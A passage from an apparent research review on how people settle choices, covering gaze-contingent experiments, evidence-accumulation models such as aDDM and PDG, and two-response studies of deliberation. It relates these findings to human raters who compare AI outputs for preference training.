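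On average, people valued a sure 100 points as much as a 50% chance of 283 points when the prompt favored the sure option, and as much as a 50% chance of 266 points when it favored the gamble. The prompt therefore changed the prize people needed by 17 points, or about 6%. The difference appeared in both experiments, including the first, in which the two staircases alternated within a session. This suggests that the prompt affected individual choices rather than making people generally more cautious or daring.

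Participants were still weighing the offers. In some trials mixed in with the staircases, one option was far better, and participants chose it at least 95% of the time. They also disliked risk overall, as people usually do with gains. The way they were paid may have affected their choices more than the prompt did. At the end of each staircase, the researchers divided the sure amount by the gamble's average payoff, so a lower ratio means more caution. The ratio averaged 0.89 in the first experiment, where every choice counted toward a bonus, and 0.77 in the second, where the researchers paid out one choice picked at random. This 0.12 gap is nearly three times the effect of the prompt in the second experiment, although the two experiments also differed in other ways.

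When participants' gaze triggered the prompt, they had looked at the target and the other option for just under 0.8 seconds each. Across all trials, they had looked at the target for less time, about 0.75 seconds compared with more than 0.9 for the other option. But the target was the last thing they looked at in 88% of trials. Le Pelley and Newell argue that these results rule out explanations based on total looking time, including the gaze cascade's loop of looking and liking. The results are still compatible with models in which evidence builds up faster for the option a person is looking at, if people keep thinking about that option after it disappears.

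The effect could also come from how people responded. They clicked the left mouse button for the option on the left and the right button for the one on the right, so someone who was nearly indifferent might have clicked the button on the side where she was last looking. This would move the staircase in the same way without making either option seem more valuable.

### Removing the options in mid-decision

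Morii and Sakagami (2015), in *The effect of gaze-contingent stimulus elimination on preference judgments*, show that the effect of the last look on choice depends on who picks the target. Eight people chose the more attractive of two abstract shapes, one of which the researchers had set as the target in advance. After a participant had looked at both shapes, the shapes disappeared the next time the participant looked at the target. Participants chose the target 49.1% of the time, so the last look had no detectable effect.

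The researchers did not set a target for another eight people. The shapes disappeared as soon as a participant looked back at either one, and participants chose the last shape they had seen 57.5% of the time. Since participants decided which shape to look at again, they could have looked back at the one they already leaned toward.

Because there were only eight participants, the result for preset targets does not rule out a true effect of about two percentage points. Participants also had more definite tastes than the researchers expected. They made the same choice about 82% of the time when a pair was repeated, even though other people had rated the shapes as close to neutral.

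As in Simion's test with faces chosen from memory, participants' eyes still drifted toward where the chosen shape had been, starting about half a second before they pressed the key. Morii and Sakagami suggest this drift may come from preparing the response.

### How far a preference moves

In a conference abstract, Bhatnagar and Orquin (2020), in *A Meta-Analysis On the Effect of Visual Attention on Choice*, pooled 18 published and unpublished articles and found that people chose the target 53.3% of the time. Bhatnagar and Orquin's full paper (2022), under the same title, gives separate results for three ways of manipulating attention:

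| What the researchers controlled | Chose the target | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Total viewing time | 54.1% | 52.3–56.0% |
| Last look | 53.2% | 51.8–54.7% |
| First look | 50.7% | 49.7–51.6% |

They also found signs of slight publication bias, so the true effects may be a little smaller. Shimojo and colleagues reported figures of almost 60%, well above the pooled estimate for viewing time. Steering people's first glance had no reliable effect on what they chose, which matters for the idea that people decide at first glance.

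An effect of four percentage points is an average over choices that the manipulation could change and choices that it could not. If it fully determined some choices and didn't affect the rest, determining about 8% of all choices would be enough to produce 54.1%. It could also have shifted every choice slightly. In the Bradley-Terry formula, 54.1% corresponds to a score gap of 0.16. Adding 0.16 to a gap of 1 raises the chance of choosing the better option from 73% to 76%, but adding it to a gap of 3 raises the chance only from 95.3% to 95.9%.

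These numbers may not apply directly to people comparing AI outputs, who usually choose when to answer. The way an interface displays the options could make attention matter more. Caltech's *peripheral visual information affects choice* describes an experiment in which the link between looking at a snack and choosing it was twice as strong when the other snack was hidden. Raters may face a similar situation when two long answers don't fit on the screen together.

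Most of these experiments direct people's attention to a random target, so the effects on choice cancel out over many choices. They don't cancel out when a display draws everyone's attention to the same thing. In *The role of attention and frames on third-party punishment and compensation choices*, Civai, Capraro and Polonio (2025) had people watch one player take money from another and then decide whether to spend their own money punishing the offender or compensating the victim. When the display drew more attention to the offender's payoff, people spent more on punishment.

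Even so, attention seems to reverse a choice only when the options are close in value. For the average participant in Le Pelley and Newell's experiments, the prompt would change the choice between a sure 100 points and a 50% chance of a prize only if the prize was between 266 and 283 points. She would take the sure points if the prize was 250 and gamble if it was 300, wherever she was looking when prompted.

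## Models of when the choice is settled

The experiments that control gaze show that some choices are still unsettled while people are looking at the options, but they don't show how long before the click people settle an ordinary choice. To estimate that, researchers build mathematical models that include a moment of commitment, then compare the choices, response times and eye movements each model predicts with recordings of real people.

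Two of these models give opposite explanations of the gaze cascade. In the attentional drift-diffusion model (aDDM), looking at an option makes people more likely to choose it, whereas in the post-decision-gaze model (PDG), people commit to an option first and then their gaze shifts to it. Both are evidence accumulation models, in which noisy considerations add up until they reach a threshold.

### The arithmetic of evidence accumulation

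A coin game works in much the same way. Suppose a coin lands heads 55% of the time, and a player tosses it until either heads or tails is five ahead. Heads stands for the better option, each toss is a piece of evidence, and the lead is the running balance. Heads wins 73% of these games, which last 23 tosses on average. If the player waits for a lead of ten, heads wins 88% of the time, but the average game takes 76 tosses.

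The drift-diffusion model is a continuous version of this game. According to Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, it grew out of methods that statisticians developed during the Second World War for deciding when to stop collecting data. The balance x starts at zero and changes over each short interval dt by

dx = m dt + s dW

Here m is the drift, the average rate at which evidence favors the first option, and s is the strength of the noise. The term dW is a random draw with mean zero and variance dt. The person commits to the first option if x reaches +B and to the second if it reaches −B. Two formulas follow:

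Chance of choosing the first option = 1 / (1 + exp(−2mB/s²))

Mean decision time = (B/m) tanh(mB/s²)

The function tanh rises from 0 toward 1 as the quantity in brackets grows. When the drift is zero, each option has a 50% chance of being chosen, and the mean decision time is B²/s², the longest it can be for a given threshold and noise level.

As the balance x moves, the effects of drift and noise on the average of exp(−2mx/s²) cancel exactly, so this average stays at its starting value of 1. If P is the chance of finishing at +B, the average at the end is P exp(−2mB/s²) + (1 − P) exp(2mB/s²). Setting this equal to 1 and solving for P gives the first formula. The second formula follows from the first. The average final balance is B(2P − 1), and because noise averages out, this also equals the drift multiplied by the mean decision time.

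The same drift, noise and threshold determine both accuracy and mean decision time, so researchers can check one against the other. When people are right 75% of the time, for example, their mean decision time should be 91% of its maximum. Palmer, Huk and Shadlen (2005), in *The effect of stimulus strength on the speed and accuracy*, tested this link with judgments of moving dots and found that the model accounted for both accuracy and response time. They had to add a constant for the time people need to take in the display and respond, since the formula covers only the decision.

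### The link to the Bradley-Terry model

The probability of choosing the first option has the same logistic form as in the Bradley-Terry model, with 2mB/s² in place of the score gap. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) note in *Preference Learning with Response Time* that this kind of accumulation "reduces exactly to the Bradley-Terry model" if response times are ignored.

In the coin game, waiting for a lead of five gives a score gap of 1 and waiting for a lead of ten gives a gap of 2, although the coin is the same. A score gap therefore depends on both how much better one option seems and how much evidence the person requires before choosing. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) model raters this way and assume they all share the same evidence threshold. They compare this to assuming a shared "temperature," which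 sets how random choices are in a Bradley-Terry model. Both teams use response times to help estimate how strong a preference is.

The shared formula also means a good Bradley-Terry fit can't show that people had a preference before they were asked. If a rater picks poem B over poem A 73% of the time, she may have a settled preference that she sometimes misreports, or she may form a preference afresh each time from considerations that usually favor B.

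The drift in the accumulation model must have a source. Krajbich, Armel and Rangel (2010), in *Visual fixations and the computation and comparison of value in simple choice*, suggest that people pick out features of a snack one after another, recall the value they have learned to attach to each, and add these values up. On this view, the learned values exist before deliberation, but the overall preference may not.

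The model also shows how well a leaning can predict a choice that is still open. If two options are equally good and the balance is halfway to the threshold for one of them, the person will choose that option 75% of the time and the other option 25% of the time.

### When looking drives the choice

Krajbich and colleagues tested whether looking at an option affects how evidence builds up. They asked 39 Caltech students to go without food for three hours and then rate 70 snacks from −10 to 10. The students then made 100 choices between pairs of snacks they had rated zero or higher, while an eye tracker followed their gaze. Afterward, they ate the snack they had chosen in one randomly selected trial.

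In the aDDM, the balance starts at zero. The person chooses the left snack if it reaches +1 and the right snack if it reaches −1. Every millisecond, the balance changes by random noise plus one of two amounts:

Looking left: d(r_left − θ r_right)

Looking right: d(θ r_left − r_right)

Here r_left and r_right are the ratings of the two snacks, d sets the speed, and θ is the fraction of its value that a snack keeps while the person looks at the other one. The best fit to the group's choices and response times had d = 0.0002 per millisecond and θ = 0.3, with noise of standard deviation 0.02 each millisecond.

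Suppose the left snack is worth 5 and the right snack 4. While the person looks left, the drift is 0.0002 × (5 − 1.2), or 0.00076 per millisecond. While she looks right, it is 0.0002 × (1.5 − 4), or −0.0005, so the balance tends to move toward the worse snack. The average drift depends on how she divides her time:

| Looking time on the better snack | Average drift per ms | Chooses the better snack | Mean decision time |
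|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.000256 | 78% | 2.2 s |
| 50% | 0.00013 | 66% | 2.4 s |
| 40% | 0.000004 | 50% | 2.5 s |

The last two columns come from putting the average drift into the formulas above. They are approximate because the drift jumps up and down as the eyes move. If looking had no effect, the drift would be 0.0002 and she would choose the better snack 73% of the time.

The aDDM reproduced several patterns in the students' behavior, including their tendencies to choose the snack they had looked at last (the last-fixation bias) and the one they had looked at longer. When Krajbich and colleagues fitted θ to each student separately, it was below 1 for 35 of the 39 and averaged 0.52, so the figure of 0.3 shouldn't be read as a typical person's value.

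They also tried a model in which looking had no influence and people simply looked longer at whichever snack was ahead. It matched the relationship between looking time and choice, but only by producing more separate looks than the students made. Even so, the researchers cautioned that their data alone could not establish that looking affects choice. They did not test a model in which people look longer at a snack because they have already committed to it.

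The effect of looking may also be smaller than the aDDM implies. With its published parameter values, the model predicts that in about 85% of trials, someone choosing between two snacks both worth 5 would pick the one she looked at for 75% of the time. In experiments that controlled viewing time, people chose the option they viewed longer in only about 54% of trials. Zylberberg and colleagues suggest that the aDDM overestimates the influence of looking because it assumes that all looking happens before the decision. If people also look at a snack because they have just chosen it, the model will treat those looks as a cause of the choice.

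### When the choice drives looking

Their alternative, the PDG model, which they published in July 2026, removes any influence of looking on choice. A trial goes like this:

1. The snacks appear, and the person takes about 0.3 seconds to see them.
2. Evidence accumulates at a rate that depends on the difference between the snacks' ratings. It makes no difference where she is looking.
3. The balance reaches a threshold and she commits. At this moment, she is equally likely to be looking at either snack.
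4. About 0.35 seconds after committing, on average, she turns her eyes to the chosen snack and keeps them there. If she is already looking at it, she doesn't move them.
5. She presses the key. This also takes some time after commitment, usually longer than moving the eyes.

She might commit at 1.6 seconds, look at her chosen snack at 1.95 seconds and press the key at 2.3 seconds. Her last look is then at the snack she chose, so the model produces a last-fixation bias even though looking had no effect on her choice. In some trials her eyes are slow or her hand is quick, so she presses the key while still looking at the snack she rejected.

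The cascade comes from variation in these delays, because sudden shifts at different times average into a smooth rise. In the model, the delay before the eyes move has a standard deviation of about 0.12 seconds, so it has ended in about 10% of trials by 0.2 seconds after commitment, 60% by 0.38 seconds and 90% by 0.5 seconds. In the remaining trials, people are looking at the chosen snack half the time by chance, so its total share of gaze at those three times is 55%, 80% and 95%. Aligning the trials at the key press spreads the rise out further, because the time people take to press the key also varies.

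The calculation can also be run backward from the share at the key press, which was about 80% in Papadopoulos and colleagues' study of AI-generated images. If PDG is correct for those participants, then in about 60% of trials they would have had time to look at their chosen image between committing to it and pressing the key.

Zylberberg and colleagues fitted the model to the choices and response times of the students studied by Krajbich and colleagues, without using gaze data, and then simulated where the students would look. The simulated cascade resembled the real one in shape and size. The match in shape is some evidence for the model, but the match in size is not, because the researchers chose the eye-movement delay to reproduce the size of the effects in the recordings.

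### Testing the two models on snack choices

A better test is to look for patterns that the two models predict differently. Zylberberg and colleagues identified two such patterns and checked for them in data from six published snack-choice studies, including the original one.

The first concerns how appealing the two snacks are overall. In the aDDM, moving the eyes from the right snack to the left changes the drift by d(1 − θ)(r_left + r_right). For snacks worth 2 and 1, that is 0.00042 per millisecond. For snacks worth 9 and 8, it is 0.00238, nearly six times as much, though the snacks differ by the same amount. The last look should therefore predict the choice better when both snacks are appealing. PDG doesn't predict this, because it assumes people turn to the snack they have chosen whether the pair is appealing or not.

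Four of the six studies had data on last fixations. The last-fixation bias did not grow with the snacks' overall value in any of the four. Either the relationship was too weak to detect or the bias shrank as overall value rose. Zylberberg and colleagues note that Ting and Gluth had recently reported a similar result.

The second prediction is that, if looking at an option helps it win, people should show a larger looking-time advantage for the chosen snack when they choose against their own earlier ratings than when they choose in line with them. If people choosing between the same snacks worth 5 and 4 spend 60% of their looking time on the better snack in half the trials and 40% in the other half, then according to the table they pick the worse snack in about 22% of the first group of trials and 50% of the second. They would therefore have looked longer at the chosen snack in 69% of the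 trials where they picked the worse one, but in only 61% of the trials where they picked the better one.

Zylberberg and colleagues found no significant difference between the two kinds of choice in any of the six studies. PDG predicts this because, in that model, the extra looking comes after commitment and doesn't depend on how good the choice was.

The aDDM had predicted clear differences that were missing in one dataset after another, which makes their absence stronger evidence than a failure to find a difference usually is. But the test relies on the ratings. If a student rated a snack 4 but wanted it more by the time she chose it, her choice would look inconsistent even though it wasn't, and such errors would blur the difference the aDDM predicts. Zylberberg and colleagues tried a version of the aDDM in which each snack's value varied randomly from trial to trial, and it still predicted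 a difference, but they accept that noise in the ratings could explain part of the mismatch.

They then tested whether the share of gaze on the chosen snack keeps rising after the key press. PDG predicts that it does, because some people press the key before their eyes have moved. For most participants, the share was higher in the 200 milliseconds after the key press than in the 200 milliseconds before it. In a model where gaze matters only because it feeds the decision, this continued rise needs a separate explanation.

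The display changed when people responded, which may explain why they turned to the chosen snack. Zylberberg and colleagues say that the rejected snack typically disappears in this kind of task, and in Krajbich and colleagues' experiment a yellow box appeared around the chosen one. Either change could have drawn people's eyes, although people usually need around 200 milliseconds to look toward something new. People may also have learned to expect the change and looked in advance. Zylberberg and colleagues suggest making the *chosen* snack disappear instead, to see whether people still turn to it.

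According to PDG, people asked to pick the option they like less end up looking at it more because they have just selected it.

### What PDG leaves unexplained

In the snack recordings, the length of the first look helped predict the choice, even in trials with three looks. If gaze were unrelated to choice until after commitment, early looks would not predict the outcome. PDG produces a link between first-look length and choice only when people commit during the first look, so it predicts no such link in trials with two or more looks. The difference in total looking time also predicted real choices better than it predicted simulated ones.

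So before committing to a snack, people must sometimes look longer at the one they will choose. Looking at it may make them favor it, as in the aDDM, or they may look longer at whatever they already favor. In both cases, they lean toward a snack before they decide.

Decision speed is also hard to explain with PDG. People choose faster between two appealing snacks than between two dull ones, even when the difference in ratings is the same. The aDDM explains this without an extra assumption, because the balance swings more widely when both snacks are valuable and so reaches a threshold sooner. PDG requires the assumption that more valuable snacks produce noisier evidence, which should also make people less accurate. With a drift of 0.0002 and the aDDM's threshold, doubling the noise variance from 0.0004 to 0.0008 cuts the mean decision time from 2.3 seconds to 1.2 and the chance of picking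 the better snack from 73% to 62%. Zylberberg and colleagues acknowledge that experiments have instead found people choosing both faster and more accurately when the options are valuable. They suggest that people may put more effort into those choices.

Brain imaging also suggests that looking at an option has some influence on choice. *Overt visual attention modulates decision-related signals in the frontal cortex* reports that looking more at an option was associated with stronger signals of accumulated value in a region involved in preparing actions. Brain imaging is generally too slow to separate looks just before a commitment from looks just after it, so this finding doesn't show how much of the cascade each model explains.

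### Combining the models

The obvious remedy is a hybrid model in which gaze influences the choice until the person commits to an option, and reflects that choice afterward. Zylberberg and colleagues built one by running the aDDM until the balance of evidence reached a threshold, then moving the model's gaze to the chosen snack about 0.2 seconds later.

The hybrid matched the relationship between overall value and the last-fixation bias better than the aDDM alone, though the researchers still count that pattern among its problems. It also incorrectly predicted that people would show a larger looking-time advantage when choosing against their ratings, and it still underestimated how well the length of the first look predicts the choice.

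This failure does not rule out the general idea. The researchers took aDDM settings already fitted to each participant and added the later eye movement to the simulations. Those settings had been fitted on the assumption that all looking happened before commitment, so they probably made the influence of looking too strong. Fitting a hybrid with both processes from the start might give a weaker influence. That hybrid would still predict a difference between consistent and inconsistent choices, but perhaps one too small to detect in these studies.

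Three other models in which looking plays a role also predicted the difference that was missing from the data. In one, looking at a snack added a fixed bonus instead of discounting the other snack. In another, the drift varied randomly between trials. In the third, from Callaway, Rangel and Griffiths (2021), *Fixation patterns in simple choice reflect optimal information sampling*, people look wherever they expect to learn the most.

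One of the paper's reviewers said that a newer model of how people search for information does predict equal looking times for the two kinds of choice. Zylberberg and colleagues fitted a version of it to the original snack data and found the same unwanted difference as in the aDDM, but they thought more realistic looking times might remove it. No model they tested accounts for all the patterns in these recordings.

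### How long before the click?

eLife published the PDG research with an editorial assessment that describes the link between attention and choice as "formed largely after rather than before" the internal decision. Zylberberg and colleagues conclude only that gaze before the report probably reflects both deciding and having decided. The early looks support this more cautious conclusion.

The length of the delay is also uncertain. In monkeys trained to answer with an eye movement, only about 0.1 seconds pass between the brain signal that marks the threshold and the movement, compared with 0.35 seconds in PDG. A reviewer also objected that the model's estimates of key-press time were about twice as long as they should be, and suspected that both delays include further deciding, perhaps about which action to take. If so, some of the time that PDG places after commitment belongs before it.

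Zylberberg and colleagues agree that their method can exaggerate the delays. Some participants took about as long over easy choices as over hard ones. The model can match this pattern only with a short decision and a long wait before the key press, though these participants may have been daydreaming or putting off the answer. Changing the eye-movement delay altered the size of the simulated effects but not their general pattern. The evidence therefore supports the view that participants committed to many of these choices hundreds of milliseconds before reporting them, but it doesn't give a more precise figure.

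In all of these models, people commit to a choice after accumulating evidence. In the PDG example, the person accumulates evidence for 1.3 seconds, then takes another 0.7 seconds to get from commitment to the key press. Of these models, PDG best fits the idea that gaze reveals a decision already made, but even in PDG the decision results from weighing the options. The model supports the claim that people commit before they report their choice, but it doesn't show whether the weighing was conscious or whether people's stated reasons are true.

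On longer tasks, the delay takes up a small part of the trial. People comparing AI-generated images took 11 seconds, so even if they had all committed as soon as their gaze began to favor one image, they would have had about ten seconds to deliberate first. A delay of a third of a second is far too short to explain the 7.5-second drift in Simion and Shimojo's peephole task, unless people there kept looking for much longer after committing than the snack choosers did.

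Applying the models to written answers takes a further step, because both the aDDM and PDG assume a person can start sampling a snack's value almost as soon as she sees the picture. Someone comparing two poems has to read them first, and until she reaches the second one she has evidence about only one option. Sawarni and colleagues note that in language tasks the time spent taking in the options may depend on the text. If a rater takes 40 seconds to click, the formula for mean decision time can't separate the time she spent reading the poems from the time she spent weighing them.

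## Tests of whether deliberation changes the first answer

Even a perfect model of when people commit to a choice would not show whether conscious reasoning contributed to it. Researchers can test this by asking for an answer before people have had much chance to reason, then letting them think and asking again. If people usually commit before they reason consciously, the extra thinking should change few answers.

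### Asking twice

Thompson and colleagues used this two-response design in 2011. Participants gave the first answer that came to mind, then saw the problem again and took as long as they liked to give a final answer, which was nearly always the same. But they could have reasoned before the first answer, since they were only told to be quick. Bago and De Neys (2017), in *Fast logic?*, made that much harder.

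One of their problems described a group of 995 engineers and 5 professional boxers. Participants were told that a person picked at random from the group was strong, and they judged whether that person was more likely to be an engineer or a boxer. Strength fits the stereotype of a boxer, but almost everyone in the group was an engineer. In other problems, participants judged whether a conclusion followed from its premises when the logical answer conflicted with common sense.

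To set a time limit, the researchers had other people simply read the problems and click on any answer, which took just under three seconds on average. In two of the four experiments, participants had three seconds to give their first answer. In two, they also had to remember a pattern of four dots in a three-by-three grid, which ties up the working memory that step-by-step reasoning needs. One of the four combined both constraints, and one used neither. Across all 419 participants, the answers to the conflicting problems went like this:

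| First answer, then final answer | Group-size problems | Logic problems |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then wrong | 56.7% | 48.1% |
| Right, then right | 30.0% | 42.3% |
| Wrong, then right | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| Right, then wrong | 3.2% | 3.6% |

People changed their answer in about 13% of the group-size problems and 10% of the logic problems. When their final answer was correct, their first answer had usually been correct too. The time limit and the memory task did not make correct first answers less common.

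Choices about money are closer to what raters do, because such choices have no correct answer. *Intuition Rather Than Deliberation Determines Selfish and Prosocial Choices* (Bago, Bonnefon and De Neys, 2021) reports seven experiments with the same design and 796 participants in total. In one game, a participant might either keep 61 points and give a stranger 39, or keep 51 and give 49, with the points later converted into money. Participants changed 16.4% of their choices in this game, 14.4% in a game about rejecting unfair offers and 16.7% in a game about contributing to a shared pot.

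In the first game, 7.6% of choices switched from generous to selfish and 8.8% from selfish to generous. These switches nearly cancelled out, so the overall share of selfish choices fell by only about one percentage point. The fast answers therefore gave almost the same group average as the answers after deliberation, but about one in six differed from what the same person chose after thinking.

Participants may not have used the extra time to think, so four of the experiments made them wait at least ten seconds before giving the final answer. Changes were still uncommon. When the first game was repeated with this delay, 11.7% of final selfish choices and 20.2% of final generous ones reversed the first answer. The fast answers were also not just guesses. In control trials where the same option was best on both selfish and generous grounds, people chose it 77% to 97% of the time.

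People may also repeat their first answer just to look consistent. To check for this, Bago and colleagues had separate groups play the first three games with a single, unhurried choice. The share of selfish choices in these groups was within seven percentage points of the share among final answers in the main experiments. This suggests that the averages were not badly distorted. But the changes in the main experiments largely canceled out, so a wish to look consistent could have suppressed changes in both directions without moving the averages much.

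### What an unchanged answer shows

Participants in these experiments had to answer within a few seconds, whether or not they had made up their minds. Their first answer therefore shows which way they were leaning but doesn't establish that they had decided. This early leaning matched the final choice about 85% to 90% of the time.

Deliberation can matter even when a rater's final answer matches her first. Suppose she likes poem B at a glance and then finds good reasons to prefer it. Her answer stays the same, but she would have switched if she had found better reasons to prefer poem A. The change rates also include some switches that deliberation didn't cause, because people sometimes answer the same question differently when asked twice. Researchers could estimate how many by having a separate group give two fast answers in a row.

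Researchers also can't easily be sure that the first answer involved no deliberation. De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, acknowledges that no agreed length of time separates intuition from deliberation, so a critic can always say the deadline was too long. However, tighter deadlines and harder memory tasks have typically made little difference. De Neys also cites comparisons of hurried or distracted people with people who can think freely. Limiting deliberation raised the share of cooperative choices by an average of 3.1% in one meta-analysis. In a large study of reasoning problems, it lowered accuracy from 62% to 52%.

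People mostly reconsider when their first answer feels doubtful. In Bago and De Neys's experiments, participants were less confident in the answers they later changed and spent longer rethinking them. *Metacognition in moral decisions* (Vega, Mata and colleagues, 2021) found that how right a quick moral judgment felt helped predict whether the person would revise it. Extreme judgments came faster and felt more right than moderate ones. This suggests that more thinking would mainly affect raters' close comparisons, as evidence accumulation models also predict.

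The 85% to 90% figure probably doesn't apply to raters who compare long answers. These problems took about three to six seconds to read, so participants had most of the relevant information when they first answered. If a rater chooses between two poems after three seconds and later changes her mind, she may be responding to lines she hadn't read when she first chose.

### Predicting choices from brain activity

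Some brain-imaging studies seem to show that people decide well before they are aware of deciding. In the best known, Soon, Brass and colleagues (2008) scanned people who pressed a left or right button whenever they felt like it and reported when they became aware of deciding. Patterns of brain activity predicted which button they would press up to about seven seconds before that moment, but with only about 60% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

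A slight leaning is enough to produce that accuracy. In the accumulation model, when two options are equally good, a balance one-fifth of the way to the threshold for one of them leads to that choice 60% of the time.

Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012) made a related argument about the slow buildup of brain activity before spontaneous movements. They modeled it as random fluctuations that trigger a movement when they cross a threshold. If so, the start of the buildup does not mark a decision, because averaging recordings aligned to the movement produces a steady rise, as it can with gaze. Their model explains when people move, not which button they press. Pressing an arbitrary button also gives people almost nothing to reason about, so these experiments are weak evidence about choices made for reasons.

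### How a leaning tilts the weighing

Early leanings can affect a choice by changing how people judge what they learn next. Russo and colleagues called this predecisional distortion. In a typical experiment, people read facts about two options one at a time. After each fact, they rate how strongly it favors either option and say which option is ahead. A comparison group rates the same facts without having a favorite. People who already have a favorite tend to read a neutral fact as support for it.

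The review in *Bayesian Revision vs. Information Distortion* describes the effect as nearly universal when information arrives over time, and lists auditors, physicians, prospective jurors and sales representatives among those who show it. The effect grows as people become more committed to the option they currently favor. *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It*, a study of medical diagnosis, reports that the effect seems to persist when people are paid to be accurate, and that earlier research has linked it to choosing the worse option.

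A small example shows how that can happen. Suppose the goldfish rater considers four features. A's rhymes are worth 2 points in its favor, while B's imagery, humor and ending are each worth 1 point in B's favor. If she weighs them all fairly, B wins by 3 points to 2. Now suppose that once either poem is ahead, she reads each new feature as half a point more favorable to it than it really is:

| Order | First feature | Second | Third | Fourth | Result |
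|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhymes first | A ahead by 2 | A by 1.5 | A by 1 | A by 0.5 | Chooses A |
| Rhymes last | B ahead by 1 | B by 2.5 | B by 4 | B by 2.5 | Chooses B |

The same rater with the same tastes chooses A in one order and B in the other. When she chooses B, she will also feel surer than the poems justify, because B's lead is larger than it should be. Her early leaning can still be overturned, since two more features in B's favor would put B ahead even in the order where she chose A. In experiments, people also sometimes change their favorite when they see strong enough evidence against it.

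If an interface leads every rater to notice the rhymes first, averaging across raters won't remove the bias toward poem A. Varying the order from rater to rater would bias some toward A and others toward the other poem, though these biases might not cancel exactly.

Simon and Holyoak found that people also revise opinions they held before the choice. In experiments published in 1999, participants rated arguments on general questions, such as whether posting a message online is like publishing a newspaper article, and later judged a lawsuit in which those arguments mattered. Their views of the separate arguments began to shift before they gave their final verdict, and had moved to support it by the time they reached it. Simon and Holyoak called these changes coherence shifts.

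*Regulating Emotions during Difficult Multiattribute Decision Making* reviews the proposed causes. Simon and colleagues propose that the mind automatically adjusts the considerations until they fit together, much as it settles on one interpretation of an ambiguous picture. Russo and colleagues suggest instead that people want consistency for its own sake.

In either case, people form their reasons before committing to a choice, and the reasons help produce it, so they are not strictly post hoc. But the person's initial leaning helped produce those reasons, so they are not independent support for the choice. Second answers may match first ones so often partly because people reconsider with evidence already skewed toward their first answer.

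Asking raters for reasons may not correct a bias toward their first answer. *Diverging Decisions?* (2025), which compares ways for juries to reach verdicts, cites research in which mock jurors distorted evidence even after being warned not to. It cautions that requiring reasons may not improve verdicts, especially if jurors give them after reaching a verdict. Similarly, a rater who fills in a comment box after clicking is giving reasons for a choice already made.

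### Moral judgments

*The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (Haidt, 2001) makes the best-known case that reasons come after judgments, at least in morality. Haidt argues that moral reasoning is usually "a post hoc construction." In his "social intuitionist" model, a situation triggers a quick feeling of approval or disapproval, which directly produces the judgment. People then look for arguments, mostly to persuade others, and those arguments can trigger new intuitions in the listeners. The model allows people to reason their way to a different judgment alone, but Haidt thinks this is rare.

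Part of Haidt's evidence is that people evaluate things automatically, often argue like lawyers defending a client, and sometimes give plausible but false explanations of their own behavior. He also argues that moral behavior is more closely tied to emotion than to reasoning. One of his examples is a story about an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, use contraception, keep it secret and suffer no harm. Many people immediately say this is wrong and mention dangers that the story has ruled out. They still say it is wrong after they run out of reasons, a response Haidt calls moral dumbfounding.

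Dumbfounding shows that the judgment didn't depend on the stated reasons, but people may still have had other reasons for it. They may be applying a rule they can't put into words, or they may not believe that such an act would turn out harmless.

*Just wrong?*, which tested for dumbfounding outside the West, recorded judgments before and after a discussion. In one study of 181 people, the share who called an act wrong moved by less than five percentage points in each of four scenarios. In another study, with 253 people, the share was about as stable in three scenarios but fell from 29.6% to 18.6% in the fourth. These are net changes, so a larger share of people may have changed their minds.

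Fine, in *Is the Emotional Dog Wagging Its Rational Tail, or Chasing It?*, replied that reasoning can interrupt an automatic judgment and that automatic judgments may come from earlier reasoning. An experimenter who observes only the moment of choice would wrongly conclude that an editor who habitually applies a rule against tidy rhymes decides without reasons.

Researchers have tested the effect of reflection mostly with dilemmas about whether to kill one person to save several, and they usually call "yes" the utilitarian answer. Greene and colleagues proposed that people need deliberation to overcome an instinctive "no". Bago and De Neys (2018) applied the two-response design to such dilemmas in *The intuitive greater good*. De Neys reports that people whose final answer was utilitarian had typically given it as their first answer too.

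Deliberation can still change enough answers to matter. In *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, 119 people gave utilitarian answers 52.9% of the time when relying on intuition, 43.7% after deliberating and 37.0% after a group discussion. The drop after deliberation means at least 9% of answers changed, and more if some people switched to utilitarian answers. The further drop after discussion fits Haidt's view that other people's arguments change minds.

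*Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* reports three experiments, with 165, 249 and 503 people. Participants who had to think about their reasons before judging were more sensitive to moral norms than those told to rely on intuition. In the first experiment, they also spent about 25% longer on the dilemmas, mostly because a few participants were very slow. Without those participants, the two groups took about equally long and the effect on judgments remained. So the instruction seems to have changed what people considered more than how long they took.

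These two papers found that reflection moved people away from sacrificing one person or toward following rules. Other evidence suggests that reasoning makes utilitarian answers more common. Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues (2020), in *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures*, linked better or more frequent reasoning to more utilitarian answers across eight studies, but those links are correlations. *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* describes an experiment in which 82 people gave utilitarian answers just as often while doing a distracting task, but took 0.75 seconds longer. It also describes later experiments in which distraction made such answers less common.

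Some of the conflict may come from how answers are labeled. In *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, Quinlan and Cohen (2025) object that researchers infer how someone reasoned from the answer alone. A person might choose to save five people for reasons unrelated to utilitarianism, or might answer at random. They make the same objection to the statistical model behind the experiments on thinking about reasons, because the model assumes that a person attending to a norm will always answer in line with it. Counting how many people change their answers avoids this problem.

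The evidence fits a weaker version of Haidt's claim, in which quick intuitions predict most final judgments but deliberation changes a substantial minority. It doesn't establish a general rule for how those judgments will change. A developer who tells raters to "think carefully" therefore can't assume that their answers will improve by a neutral standard, because the wording of the instruction may determine which considerations they think about.

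### Raters who stop to think

The obvious experiment for RLHF is to randomly assign some raters to state their criteria before comparing two AI answers, then check whether they choose differently from other raters. No trial published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have done quite this, but a few studies come close.

*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how raters read pairs of AI responses. Raters who agreed with one another were more likely to reread, while those who disagreed were more likely to go back and forth between the responses at least twice. The researchers did not control who reread, so these patterns don't establish that rereading helps people reach a shared judgment, though it may. An evenly matched pair could cause both the back-and-forth reading and the disagreement. Raters also picked a reason for each choice from a short list that included "more helpful" and "more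 accurate." Those who gave the same reason were not reliably more likely to agree on the choice.

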